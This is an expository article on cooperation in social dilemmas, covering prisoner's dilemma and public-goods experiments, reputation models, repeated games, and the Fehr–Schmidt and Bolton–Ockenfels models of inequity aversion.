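# Social preferences and free riding as explanations of cooperation in social dilemmas

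## Social dilemmas and what people do in them

A social dilemma is a game in which each player earns more by not cooperating, but all of them earn more if all cooperate than if none does. Examples include tax evasion, overfishing, greenhouse gas emissions and shared projects in which everyone hopes somebody else will do the work. Researchers have studied social dilemmas in experiments since the 1950s, usually with strangers playing for money. *The Cooperation Databank* (Spadaro, Tiddi and colleagues, 2022) catalogues 2,636 such studies from 78 societies, with 356,283 participants. In the simplest of these experiments, a player who cared only about money would never cooperate, but many people do. One explanation is that they have social preferences, meaning that they care about other people's payoffs, intentions or character as well as their own payoff. The rival explanation is that people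 are selfish but cooperate because they want to protect their reputation, make mistakes or misunderstand the rules.

### The two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide separately and at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) use a version in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b greater than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. The first entry in each cell is the row player's payoff.

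| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − c, b − c | −c, b |
| **Defect** | b, −c | 0, 0 |

In *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, Barcelo and Capraro (2014) offered online workers stakes of b = 30 cents and c = 10 cents. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 20 cents and defecting earns 30. Against a defector, cooperating loses 10 cents and defecting loses nothing. Defecting is 10 cents better in both cases. Game theorists call a strategy that is best whatever the others do a *dominant strategy*. If both players follow it, they earn nothing, when they could have earned 20 cents each by cooperating.

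Mutual defection is also the only *Nash equilibrium* of the game in money terms. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only his own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could gain 10 cents by switching.

Many experiments use a looser prisoner's dilemma, in which the four payoffs need not come from a single b and c. A player must earn the most by defecting against a cooperator, less from mutual cooperation, less still from mutual defection, and the least by cooperating against a defector. Most researchers also require two cooperators to earn more in total than a cooperator and a defector. With a single b and c, a player always gains exactly c by defecting, but in the looser game the gain can depend on whether the other player cooperates. This difference matters for some of the evidence below.

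The public-goods game extends the problem to a group. Each of N players receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally, so that every member gets back m, the marginal return, for each unit that anyone contributes. A player's payoff is

π = endowment − own contribution + m × total contributions.

Suppose four players have 20 tokens each and m is 0.4. A token that a player keeps is worth 1 to him. If he contributes it, each of the four players gets 0.4, so the group gets 1.6 but he gets only 0.4. He therefore loses 0.6 on every token he contributes, however much the others contribute.

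| Players contributing all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

Free riding means contributing nothing while benefiting from what others contribute. A player who stops contributing to a fully cooperative group raises his own earnings from 32 to 44 and lowers those of the other three by 8 each. If all four do the same, each earns 20. In monetary terms, contributing nothing is thus the dominant strategy, and universal free riding is the only Nash equilibrium. The game is a dilemma only if m lies between 1/N (here 0.25) and 1. If m were below 1/N, contributions would reduce the group's total earnings, and if it were above 1, each player would profit from his own contribution.

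The two games are closely related. Contributing a token costs a player 1 − m, after subtracting the m he gets back, and gives m to each other member. When there are two players and each must contribute everything or nothing, this is a prisoner's dilemma with b/c = m/(1 − m).

In a *one-shot* game, players choose once, normally without learning who their partners are. In a *repeated* game, they play a series of rounds, either in the same group throughout or in groups that the experimenter reshuffles. Cooperating in an early round may lead others to cooperate later, so even a selfish player may have a reason to cooperate in a repeated game. Fehr and Charness (2023), in *Social Preferences*, defend the one-shot anonymous experiment because it excludes future material benefits and concern for reputation, but they concede that it may also exclude important parts of real social life.

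An experimenter cannot tell from a single choice why a player made it. Someone who contributes 10 tokens may wish to give 10 regardless, or may expect the others to give 10 and wish to match them. The *strategy method* therefore asks a player to state a choice for every possible choice of the others, before learning what they chose. In the 20-token game, the player fills in a table with 21 lines, one for each average contribution by the others from 0 to 20. The table then determines the real contribution of one randomly chosen group member, which gives players a reason to fill it in carefully. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr brought the method to public-goods games in 2001, and Wolff (2017), among others, has followed their design. A conditional cooperator, who cooperates only if others do, writes down larger contributions as the others' average rises. An unconditional cooperator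 contributes regardless of what the others do, and a free rider fills the table with zeros. Even the full table does not reveal a conditional cooperator's motive. Wolff points out that conditional cooperation may be a preference in its own right, or may come from an underlying concern with reciprocity, inequality or efficiency.

### Money and utility

Every number so far is a material payoff, the money a player receives. A player's utility, by contrast, represents how he ranks whole outcomes, including everything in them that he cares about. An experimenter can set the money but not the utility. Fehr and Charness therefore deny that the standard experiments are games in the strict sense, because the definition of a game includes the players' preferences, which are unknown in the laboratory.

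Suppose that a player in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with b = 30 and c = 10, dislikes taking advantage of a cooperator as much as he would dislike losing 15 cents. Defecting against a cooperator is now worth 30 − 15 = 15 to him, less than the 20 he gets by cooperating. Against a defector he still prefers to defect. He therefore has no dominant strategy, and his choice depends on the probability p he assigns to the other player cooperating. Cooperation is worth 20p − 10(1 − p) to him and defection 15p, so he cooperates if p exceeds two thirds. If both players feel this way and each knows that the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria, even though the monetary payoffs are still those of a prisoner's dilemma.

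Cooperation in these experiments therefore counts against the assumption that players both want only money for themselves and understand how to get it, but it doesn't refute game theory. Researchers disagree about which half of the assumption to reject.

### The regularities

The figures below are typical values and vary with the details of the experiment. *Public Goods* (Ledyard 1993), which became the standard survey of the early work, lists twelve design decisions behind even a very simple public-goods experiment, from the sex of the participants to whether they may talk. For each decision, at least one experimenter had found a significant effect on contributions.

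**People cooperate a good deal at first.** Ledyard describes an experiment in which four students each receive $5 and the experimenter doubles their contributions, so m is 0.5. Total contributions generally fall between $8 and $12, or 40 to 60 percent of the possible $20. Individual contributions tend to cluster at nothing, half the endowment and all of it, according to Capraro and Halpern.

One-shot prisoner's dilemmas produce similar levels of cooperation. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, had participants play eight versions of the game without learning any results in between. Depending on the version, cooperation ranged from 28 to 49 percent among students at Nottingham and from 40 to 60 percent among online workers. When a further 1,609 online workers each played one version, the range was 47 to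 64 percent. Of the students, 25 percent defected in all eight games and 8 percent cooperated in all of them. The other two thirds cooperated in some games and defected in others.

Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, in *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, pooled studies from 1956 to 2017 and found that cooperation had, if anything, risen. It is less clear whether cooperation differs between countries. *Cross-cultural variation in cooperation*, a meta-analysis of 1,506 studies from 70 societies, reports very little variation after allowing for differences in study design. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, gave the same task to representative samples in 125 countries and found cooperation rates from 28 to 92 percent, with 69 percent overall. Their samples are far better than the usual student samples, but in their version of the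 prisoner's dilemma the benefit of mutual cooperation went to a climate charity, so the 69 percent may partly measure what people think of the charity.

**Cooperation declines with repetition.** Contributions to a public good drift downward over a series of rounds, and they are often extremely low in the last round of a series with a known end, as Fehr and Charness note. After two decades of work on the decline, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) still called it a lingering puzzle in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*. *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003), a meta-analysis of 27 studies with 711 groups, found that contributions were also lower when participants had experience from earlier experiments, and higher when group members could communicate or stayed together for the whole session.

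**Cooperation rises when giving costs less and benefits others more.** In public-goods games, contributions increase with m, the amount each group member receives per token contributed. Zelmer confirms this effect, and Goeree (2002) calls it the most consistent in the field. Goeree adds that raising m changes two things. In a group of four, raising it from 0.4 to 0.75 cuts the net cost of giving a token from 0.6 to 0.25 and increases the total benefit to the other three from 1.2 to 2.25. The rise in contributions alone therefore doesn't show which change people respond to.

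Researchers have disagreed more about the prisoner's dilemma. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, compared 96 studies and concluded that the best predictor of cooperation in one-shot games was risk, the loss from cooperating with someone who defects. Gächter and colleagues reanalysed the 73 one-shot or randomly matched games in that data, keeping only the 36 that met both conditions for a prisoner's dilemma given above. The estimated effect of risk shrank from −0.255 to −0.045 and was no longer significant, though 36 games is a small sample. In their own experiments, they varied the payoffs one at a time and found no effect of risk. The gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection affected cooperation in every sample. When this gain rose from 100 to 300 units, average cooperation increased by about 10 percentage points among the students and by 5 and 8 points in the two online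 samples.

The relation between payoffs and cooperation is weaker across studies. One common index divides the gain from mutual cooperation by the difference between the best and worst payoffs, which equals (b − c)/(b + c). The estimates in the *Supplementary Materials for Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, which cover 511 American studies, imply that raising b/c from 2 to 5 would add only about four percentage points to a cooperation rate near one half. Allowing participants to communicate adds about thirteen. The same analysis detected no difference in cooperation between studies that paid money and studies with hypothetical payoffs.

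**The effect of group size depends on the game.** Larger groups contribute somewhat more to a public good when m is fixed, though Zelmer found only a weak effect. Barcelo and Capraro found that larger groups cooperate less when the other members must share a fixed benefit b.

When contributions have fallen by the end of the planned rounds and the experimenter unexpectedly announces another series under the same rules, contributions go back up in the first new round. James Andreoni reported this in 1988, and it has been hard to explain with simple accounts of the decline ever since.

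These facts have several competing explanations. Selfish players may cooperate to protect their reputation, or because they make mistakes or misunderstand the game. Other players may have social preferences. Inequity-averse people dislike earning less or more than others, while people with social-welfare preferences care about the group's total payoff and the payoff of its worst-off member. Reciprocal people treat others according to how they have behaved or what they seem to intend. Altruists value another person's gain whatever that person does, and some people may simply enjoy giving.

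## What self-interest predicts, once and with repetition

The simplest theory of these games assumes that every player wants only money for himself, understands the rules and makes no mistakes. In a one-shot game, defection and free riding are then dominant strategies, so a player's belief p about the other's choice doesn't affect his own. The theory therefore predicts no cooperation, whatever the values of b, c and the group size N, as long as m is below 1.

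A change in m should make no difference until m passes 1, when a player should switch from contributing nothing to contributing everything. The theory therefore cannot explain why people respond to m and to the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma.

Self-interest explains cooperation much better when people play repeatedly than when they play once. How much a selfish player will cooperate for the sake of later rounds depends on what the players know about each other and about when the game will end.

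### Backward induction

Suppose that two selfish players know they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times, with b = 30 cents and c = 10 cents. Nothing follows round ten, so both defect in it, as they would in a one-shot game. In round nine, each player knows that the other will defect in round ten whatever happens now. Cooperating in round nine would cost 10 cents and bring no benefit, so both defect again. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to round one. Game theorists call this *backward induction*. The two players earn nothing, whereas ten rounds of cooperation would have earned them $2 each. The argument works for any known number of rounds, and for the public-goods game too.

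The prediction that players will defect from the first round on requires more than selfishness. Both players' selfishness and the number of rounds must be *common knowledge*, meaning that both players know these facts, both know that both know them, and so on without end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible.

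### The reputation model

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) keeps the number of rounds fixed but lets one player think there is a small chance that her partner plays *tit-for-tat*. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A selfish partner can exploit this doubt by behaving like a tit-for-tat player until close to the end.

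A three-round game is enough to show how this works. Anna is selfish, and Ben knows it. Anna thinks Ben plays tit-for-tat with probability q = 0.4 and is otherwise selfish. The payoffs are again b = 30 and c = 10.

In round three, Anna and a selfish Ben both defect, while a tit-for-tat Ben copies Anna's choice from round two. Cooperating in round two therefore costs Anna 10 cents and brings her 30 cents in round three with probability 0.4. That is an average gain of 12 cents, more than the cost, so she cooperates. A selfish Ben defects in round two because Anna will defect in round three whatever he does.

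In round one, a selfish Ben has a reason to cooperate. If he defects, Anna will know he is selfish, since a tit-for-tat player always starts by cooperating, and she will defect for the rest of the game. If he cooperates, he gives up 10 cents, but she learns nothing about him and cooperates in round two, when he can defect and collect 30 cents. Anna also cooperates in round one, because a tit-for-tat Ben would cooperate in return in round two.

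| Round | Anna | Ben, if selfish | Ben, if tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| 3 | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |

Anna earns 10 cents in total if Ben is selfish and 70 if he isn't, an average of 34, compared with 30 if she defects throughout. In this short game she cooperates only if q is above c/b, which is one third.

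In a long game, a much smaller q is enough. Kreps and colleagues show that the payoffs and q set an upper limit on the number of rounds in which anyone defects, regardless of the game's length. With the payoffs used here, a selfish Ben is certain to imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than 2 + 5/q rounds remain. If q is 0.1, that threshold is 52 rounds, whether the game lasts 100 rounds or 1,000. Kreps and colleagues describe their limits as loose, so the actual end phase may be far shorter.

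Anna doesn't need to doubt that Ben is selfish. Suppose she knows he is, but he isn't sure that she knows. He will still imitate tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive her, and she will pretend to be deceived because she earns more that way. Kreps and colleagues extend this argument to further levels of knowledge about what the other player knows. Selfish players can cooperate until near the end as long as Ben's selfishness is not common knowledge.

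Whether players cooperate also depends on what they are unsure about. In a second version of the model, each player thinks the other may prefer mutual cooperation to taking advantage of a cooperator. Cooperating until the last few rounds is then an equilibrium, but so is defecting throughout, and players cooperate only if each expects the other to. If only one player is unsure about the other's preferences, defection is the only equilibrium.

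The reputation model therefore explains why Anna and a selfish Ben would cooperate even though neither cares about others, but it depends on a suspicion that someone might not be purely selfish. If nobody had ever met a reciprocator, it would be hard to explain where that suspicion came from.

### Experiments with a known end

If reputation makes people cooperate, those who keep the same partner should cooperate more than those who change partners every round, and cooperation should collapse near the end of the game. Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this reputation model by controlling whether participants could build a reputation. They also manipulated participants' beliefs about whether the opponent might be irrational or altruistic. In one condition, 14 people played 200 one-shot games with changing partners, so a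 good reputation was of no use. The results strongly supported the reputation model and also pointed to "homemade altruism", Andreoni and Miller's term for a tendency to cooperate that people bring to the laboratory. The two findings are compatible because a few people who cooperate for its own sake give selfish players someone to imitate.

The collapse of cooperation at the end of finitely repeated games is one of the most regular findings in the field. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) reports a meta-study by Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, which found that cooperation in finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas always dropped close to zero in the last round.

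It is less clear whether experience eventually leads players to defect from the first round, as backward induction implies. Selten and Stoecker had people play a series of finitely repeated games and tracked the round in which each player intended to start defecting. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) point out that this study used a single set of payoffs and partly inferred the players' intentions. Selten and Stoecker acknowledged that the shift towards earlier defection might slow down and leave cooperation stable at some level.

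### Repetition without a known end

Backward induction starts from a known last round. Players in an *indefinitely repeated* game can't identify one, because after every round the game continues with a fixed probability w. Such a game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, so a game with w = 0.75 averages four rounds. Roth and Murnighan introduced this procedure to the laboratory in 1978.

Suppose that a player's partner follows the *grim* strategy: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for ever. A player who always cooperates earns b − c in every round, or (b − c)/(1 − w) in expectation. A player who defects at once earns b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good if

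(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b, which simplifies to w ≥ c/b.

With b = 30 and c = 10, the continuation probability w must be at least one third for cooperation to be worth as much as defection. At w = 0.5, cooperation is worth 40 cents and defection 30. At w = 0.25, cooperation is worth only about 27 cents, so a selfish player defects. The same formula applies to a game that never ends but whose players discount the future. In that game, w is the *discount factor*, the value today of a cent received one round later.

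In a public-goods game where everyone stops contributing after the first defection, the corresponding condition is w ≥ (1 − m)/(m(N − 1)). For four players and m = 0.4, w must be at least 0.5. Self-interest thus predicts that payoffs and group size can affect cooperation in indefinitely repeated games but not in one-shot games.

Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible without making it certain. If a player expects his partner to defect in every round, his best reply is to do the same, so permanent defection is always an equilibrium as well. A selfish player therefore has to consider how likely his partner is to cooperate. If he must choose between the grim strategy and permanent defection, the grim strategy pays only if the probability that his partner also plays it exceeds

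c(1 − w) / (w(b − c)).

In the example, this threshold is 50 percent when w is 0.5 and about 6 percent when w is 0.9, so cooperation is risky in the first case and fairly safe in the second.

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices, to see whether people behave this way. The participants played many repeated games in a row, usually with a new partner for each game. The table gives regression estimates of the percentage who would cooperate in the first round of a game with payoffs equivalent to b = 30 and c = 10.

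| | w = 0.105 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First repeated game | 49 | 55 | 62 |
| Seventh | 30 | 49 | 69 |
| Fifteenth | 20 | 50 | 81 |

The prospect of future rounds makes only a small difference to how often beginners cooperate, but by the fifteenth game the difference is 61 percentage points. This is why the earliest experiments, in which people played a single repeated game, found so little effect.

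The raw data show a similar pattern. In the first round of the seventh game, 14 percent of participants cooperated in treatments where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and 49 percent cooperated in treatments where it could. Cooperation rates were high only where cooperating had the higher expected payoff even for someone who thought his partner quite likely to defect. One treatment, with w = 0.75, easily met the equilibrium condition, but the loss from cooperating with a defector was eight times the gain from mutual cooperation, and very few people cooperated. A theory in which selfish players are unsure what their partners will do explains these results well.

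People's strategies also look much like those the theory supposes. Permanent defection, the grim strategy and tit-for-tat accounted for at least 70 percent of play in 11 of the 17 treatments with estimates reported by Dal Bó and Fréchette. Unconditional cooperation was rare. Support from public-goods games is weaker. In an experiment by Lugovskyy and colleagues, contributions were no higher with a random ending than with a known one, although they fell more sharply between the first and last rounds when the ending was known.

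### Are the cooperators selfish?

Selfish players could produce all of these patterns, but so could altruists who also dislike losing money. In *Who cooperates in repeated games*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) therefore examined whether the people who cooperate are the generous ones. Their 278 participants, mostly students from the Boston area, played a series of indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas with w = 7/8 and b/c equal to 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. The computer reversed each intended choice with probability 1/8. Cooperation could have been an equilibrium at all four ratios without these errors, since c/b was at most two thirds and so always below w, but the errors made permanent defection the only equilibrium when b/c was 1.5.

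Each participant then played a *dictator game*, dividing $6 between himself and a stranger who had no say. Giving money away in this game brings no future benefit, so it serves as a measure of altruism. Forty-five percent gave something, and the average gift was $1.07.

Givers cooperated about as often as those who kept everything when cooperation could be an equilibrium, with an estimated difference of 4 percentage points that was not significant. They cooperated about 16 points more often when permanent defection was the only equilibrium. Most participants also rated earning the most points in the long run as a more important reason for cooperating than helping the other player or doing the right thing.

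Altruism thus seems to matter mainly where self-interest gives no reason to cooperate. The evidence for this contrast is only suggestive, because it includes just three sessions at the lowest ratio. The gap between the two estimates was significant only with controls for personal characteristics such as age and gender. A dictator game also cannot identify people who are generous only to those who have cooperated with them.

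Reuben and Suetens (2012) tested whether players cooperate out of reciprocity or for future gain by letting them make their choice depend on whether the current round was the last. As Dal Bó and Fréchette recount, players cooperated more when the game might continue, and few cooperated in the last round even after learning that the other player had done so. Most of the apparent reciprocity in that experiment was an attempt to secure cooperation in future rounds.

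Ghidoni and Suetens (2019), in *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games*, also found cooperation that self-interest does not explain. Their 540 participants each played 50 indefinitely repeated dilemmas, in which the two players chose either simultaneously or one after the other. Moving second removes the risk of cooperating with a defector. As the theory predicts, sequential play raised cooperation by 35 to 45 percentage points in games where that risk had been holding people back. But in the one version where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, 44 percent of second movers still answered cooperation with cooperation during the last twenty games, which a selfish player should never do. This figure overstates how common reciprocators were, because first movers rarely cooperated in that version and a few participants accounted for most of the cooperative replies. Across all versions,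 second movers who had chosen an equal split of money in an earlier task were about 8 percentage points more likely to reciprocate.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette concluded that cooperation can arise with experience only where it is a possible equilibrium. The results of Dreber and colleagues fit this less well. At their lowest ratio, 54 percent of participants still cooperated in the first round of their last four games. They had played only about eleven games each, against 33 to 77 in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment, so their cooperation might have faded with more practice.

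### Strangers who meet once

None of these arguments explains cooperation in the anonymous one-shot game, where a player has no reputation to protect. The reputation model can explain why lasting partners cooperate early and stop at the end, but for strangers it predicts defection, as dominance does.

Practice reduces cooperation between strangers without eliminating it. In the six one-shot treatments in Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data, between 5 and 42 percent of participants still cooperated in the seventh game, depending on the treatment. If people are purely self-interested, these choices must come from error or misunderstanding. The decline with practice gives that explanation some support, but people who cooperate only when others do would also stop cooperating after meeting enough defectors.

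## Inequity aversion

Unless they are making a mistake, strangers who cooperate in a one-shot game must want something besides money for themselves. Fehr and Charness explain why the simplest possibility, that they value other people's earnings, isn't enough. In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Many responders reject low offers, which an altruist would never do. Spite would explain the rejections, but not why many people give money away in a dictator game.

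Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A theory of fairness, competition and cooperation*, used a single motive, inequity aversion, to explain why responders reject low offers and why dictators give money away. An inequity-averse person will give up some money to make earnings more equal, whether he is behind or ahead. Rejecting a low offer closes a gap that puts the responder behind, and giving money away narrows a gap that puts the dictator ahead.

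### The Fehr–Schmidt model

In a group of N players, the utility of player i is

U = πᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(πⱼ − πᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(πᵢ − πⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over all the other players j. The first sum adds up how far richer players are ahead of him, and α is the weight he puts on it. The second adds up how far he is ahead of poorer players, with weight β. Dividing by N − 1 stops inequality from mattering more just because the group is larger. The player compares himself with each of the others but doesn't care about inequality between them. A selfish player has α = β = 0, and Fehr and Schmidt assume that every population contains some selfish people.

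In the earlier public-goods game with four players and m = 0.4, three full contributors earn 24 each and a lone free rider earns 44. Each contributor earns 20 less than one of the three other players, so his utility is 24 − 20α/3. The free rider earns 20 more than each of the other three, so his utility is 44 − 20β.

The weights are easiest to interpret with two players. Someone with β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to a poorer partner. With β = 1, he would be willing to throw a dollar away to reduce his lead. Fehr and Schmidt find that implausible, so they require 0 ≤ β < 1. They put no upper limit on α. Someone with α = 4 would pay a dollar to reduce a richer partner's earnings by $1.25.

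They also assume that α is at least as large as β. Their evidence comes from a 1989 study by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, who asked people to rank divisions of money between themselves and another person. The participants strongly disliked earning less than the other person. Many also disliked earning more, but less strongly.

### When an inequity-averse player contributes

Everyone receives the same amount from the common pool, so any two players' earnings differ by exactly as much as their contributions do. Suppose that each of the others contributes either everything or nothing, and let f be the share of them who free ride. If a player contributes one more token, three things change:

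- He loses 1 − m in money.
- He falls one token further behind each free rider, which costs him αf.
- His lead over each contributor shrinks by one token, which is worth β(1 − f) to him.

He therefore contributes if β(1 − f) − αf is at least 1 − m, which rearranges to

f ≤ (β + m − 1)/(α + β).

If β is below 1 − m, the right-hand side is negative and the player never contributes, even when everyone else does. At m = 0.4, he needs a β of at least 0.6 to contribute. A player whose β is high enough will contribute only if few enough of the others free ride.

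Suppose that N = 4, m = 0.4 and α = β = 0.8. The limit on f is then 0.2/1.6 = 0.125. One free rider among the three others makes f one third, so a single free rider is enough to stop this player contributing. The earnings and utilities confirm it:

| The other three | He contributes 20: earnings | Utility | He contributes 0: earnings | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contribute 20 | 32 | 32 | 44 | 28 |
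| Two contribute 20, one free rides | 24 | 18.7 | 36 | 25.3 |

When he doesn't know what the others will do, the same rule applies to the share of free riders he expects, because the utility function is linear. He contributes only if he thinks each of the others is at least 87.5 percent likely to contribute.

With four players and m = 0.4, no choice of α and β within Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions would let contributors tolerate even one free rider. Since α is at least β and β is less than 1, the limit on f is always below m/2. (Replacing α with β gives at most 1/2 − (1 − m)/(2β), which rises with β and reaches m/2 when β is 1.) At m = 0.4 the limit is therefore below 0.2, but one free rider among three others makes f one third. Larger groups and higher returns allow more free riders. With ten players, m = 0.75 and α = β = 0.8, the limit is 0.34, so seven contributors could tolerate three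 free riders.

If the other three players contribute 5, 10 and 20 tokens, the player with α = β = 0.8 contributes 5. Up to that point, each token he contributes brings his payoff closer to those of all three. Beyond it, he starts to earn less than the lowest contributor. He is thus a conditional cooperator, but in a group of four with m = 0.4 he matches the lowest contribution rather than the average.

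If all four players have a β above 0.6, any outcome in which they contribute the same amount, from 0 to 20 tokens, is a Nash equilibrium. When each contributes g tokens, each earns 20 + 0.6g, so they would all be best off if everyone contributed everything. But nobody wants to contribute more than the others, so universal free riding is also an equilibrium. Like repetition among selfish players, inequity aversion makes cooperation possible among these players but does not ensure it.

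The model also explains why contributions rise with m even when m is below 1, which self-interest alone cannot account for. When m is higher, a person needs a smaller β to contribute and will tolerate more free riders. People with a higher α dislike being exploited more, so they tolerate fewer free riders before they stop contributing, but they are also the most willing to punish free riders if the rules allow it.

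### How much cooperation the model predicts

Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of α and β that fits behaviour in ultimatum games. A responder offered a share s of less than half accepts if s − α(1 − 2s) is at least zero, so the lowest share he accepts reveals his α. A proposer who offers half, when he could safely offer a little less, has a β of at least 0.5.

| Share of people | α | β | Lowest share accepted |
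|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1/4 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | 1/3 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 | 4/9 |

With four players and m = 0.5, a contributor needs a β of at least 0.5, and 40 percent of people have a β that high. One player with a lower β is enough to end cooperation, so all four must meet the threshold. The probability of that is 0.4⁴, or 2.6 percent. The model therefore predicts zero contributions in almost every group, even though 40 percent of people would contribute if everyone else did.

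To test this, Fehr and Schmidt looked at the last round of repeated public-goods games, where players understand the rules and have no future rounds to consider. Across twelve sets of results with 1,042 participants, 73 percent contributed nothing, with individual sets ranging from 54 to 89 percent. The proportion fell as m rose. In experiments by Isaac and Walker, 83 percent contributed nothing at m = 0.3 and 57 percent at m = 0.75.

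Competitive markets produce a similar result. Roth and colleagues had nine proposers compete to make the best offer to one responder. In all four countries where they ran the experiment, the responder was getting almost everything within five or six rounds. Fehr and Schmidt prove that this is the only equilibrium outcome whatever the players' α and β. No proposer can make the outcome equal by himself, so a fair-minded one may as well try to win. Similarly, a contributor facing a free rider cannot make the outcome equal by continuing to contribute.

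This explains why people with social preferences so often end up acting selfishly much better than it explains why they cooperate. The 27 percent who still contributed something in the last round are far more than the model allows, and Fehr and Schmidt suggest that random choice may account for much of the difference. They also acknowledge that an equilibrium theory can't explain how play changes over time, so the model doesn't account for the early rounds, when people contribute around half of their endowments. Optimism about others' contributions could explain the unexplained cooperation only if it were extreme. At m = 0.5, a player with α = 1 and β = 0.6 contributes only if he expects no more than about 6 percent of the others to free ride.

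### The Bolton–Ockenfels model

Bolton and Ockenfels (2000) explained the same experiments differently in *ERC* (equity, reciprocity and competition). In their model, each player cares about his own earnings and his share of the group's total. For any given earnings, he is happiest with an equal share, 1/N in a group of N, and he doesn't care how the others divide the rest.

Suppose a player in a group of four earns 20, while the others earn either 20 each or 0, 20 and 40. In the Bolton–Ockenfels model he is equally happy in both cases, because he gets a quarter of the total either way. In the Fehr–Schmidt model he is less happy in the second case, because he dislikes both earning less than the richest player and earning more than the poorest. With α = β = 0.8, his utility is 20 in the first case and 9.3 in the second.

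The models also treat small inequalities differently. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, the first cent of inequality lowers utility as much as the hundredth. In the Bolton–Ockenfels model, a very small departure from an equal share barely lowers utility. Fehr and Schmidt point out that the Bolton–Ockenfels model therefore rules out contributions in the standard public-goods game for any m below 1. If the highest contributor gives more than some of the others, his share of the total payoff is below 1/N, so giving less brings him both more money and a fairer share. If everyone contributes the same positive amount, a player can still gain 1 − m per token from a small cut, and the effect on his share is too small to outweigh that gain. Someone therefore always wants to contribute less unless all contributions are zero. Players in the prisoner's dilemma can't make small cuts, so mutual cooperation can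 be an equilibrium there.

Neither model exactly fits how people behave in dictator games. In an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, about 20 percent of dictators gave nothing, 60 percent gave something but less than half, and 20 percent gave exactly half. The Fehr–Schmidt model cannot explain the 60 percent, because it predicts that a dictator gives half if his β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. It could explain them if each extra dollar of advantage hurt more than the last, but it would then be harder to use. Under the Bolton–Ockenfels model, a dictator who still wants more money should keep slightly more than an equal share, so the model cannot explain those who gave exactly half. The models also differ in whether people compare themselves with each individual or with the average, which Fehr and Schmidt regard as an empirical question.

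### The dispute over the parameters

The Fehr–Schmidt distribution of α and β led to an unusually bitter argument, which began when Shaked emailed his pamphlet *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion* (2005) to more than 300 game theorists. In *Experimental economics*, Binmore and Shaked (2010) used inequity aversion as a case study of what they thought was wrong with the field. They argued that Fehr and Schmidt had not really derived their parameters from ultimatum games, because many other distributions would fit those games equally well. They also accused Fehr and Schmidt of feeling "free to change the parameters of their model" to suit new data. In three later papers on employment contracts, Fehr and his co-authors had replaced the four types of people with two, making 60 percent selfish and giving the other 40 percent α = 2 and β = 0.6.

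Fehr and Schmidt replied in *On Inequity Aversion* (2009) while the criticism was still in press. They said they had claimed only that their distribution was consistent with the evidence, not that ultimatum games identify a single distribution, and that they had called their own test crude at the time. They used two types in the later papers because solving those games with four types would have been very tedious, and they kept the same two types in all three papers although the games differed. Some of their predictions, such as the one about competing proposers, don't depend on the distribution.

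Binmore and Shaked conceded that inequity aversion predicts behavior in public goods games without punishment no worse than the assumption that people only want money. Fehr and Schmidt consider this an achievement, because their model makes the same prediction without denying that many people have social preferences. Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, sided with them and called Binmore and Shaked's critique deeply flawed. In a rejoinder, again titled *Experimental Economics*, Binmore and Shaked answered that neither reply had disputed any of their facts. They accepted that social preferences are real, but stressed that about 90 percent of players defect in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma after about ten trials.

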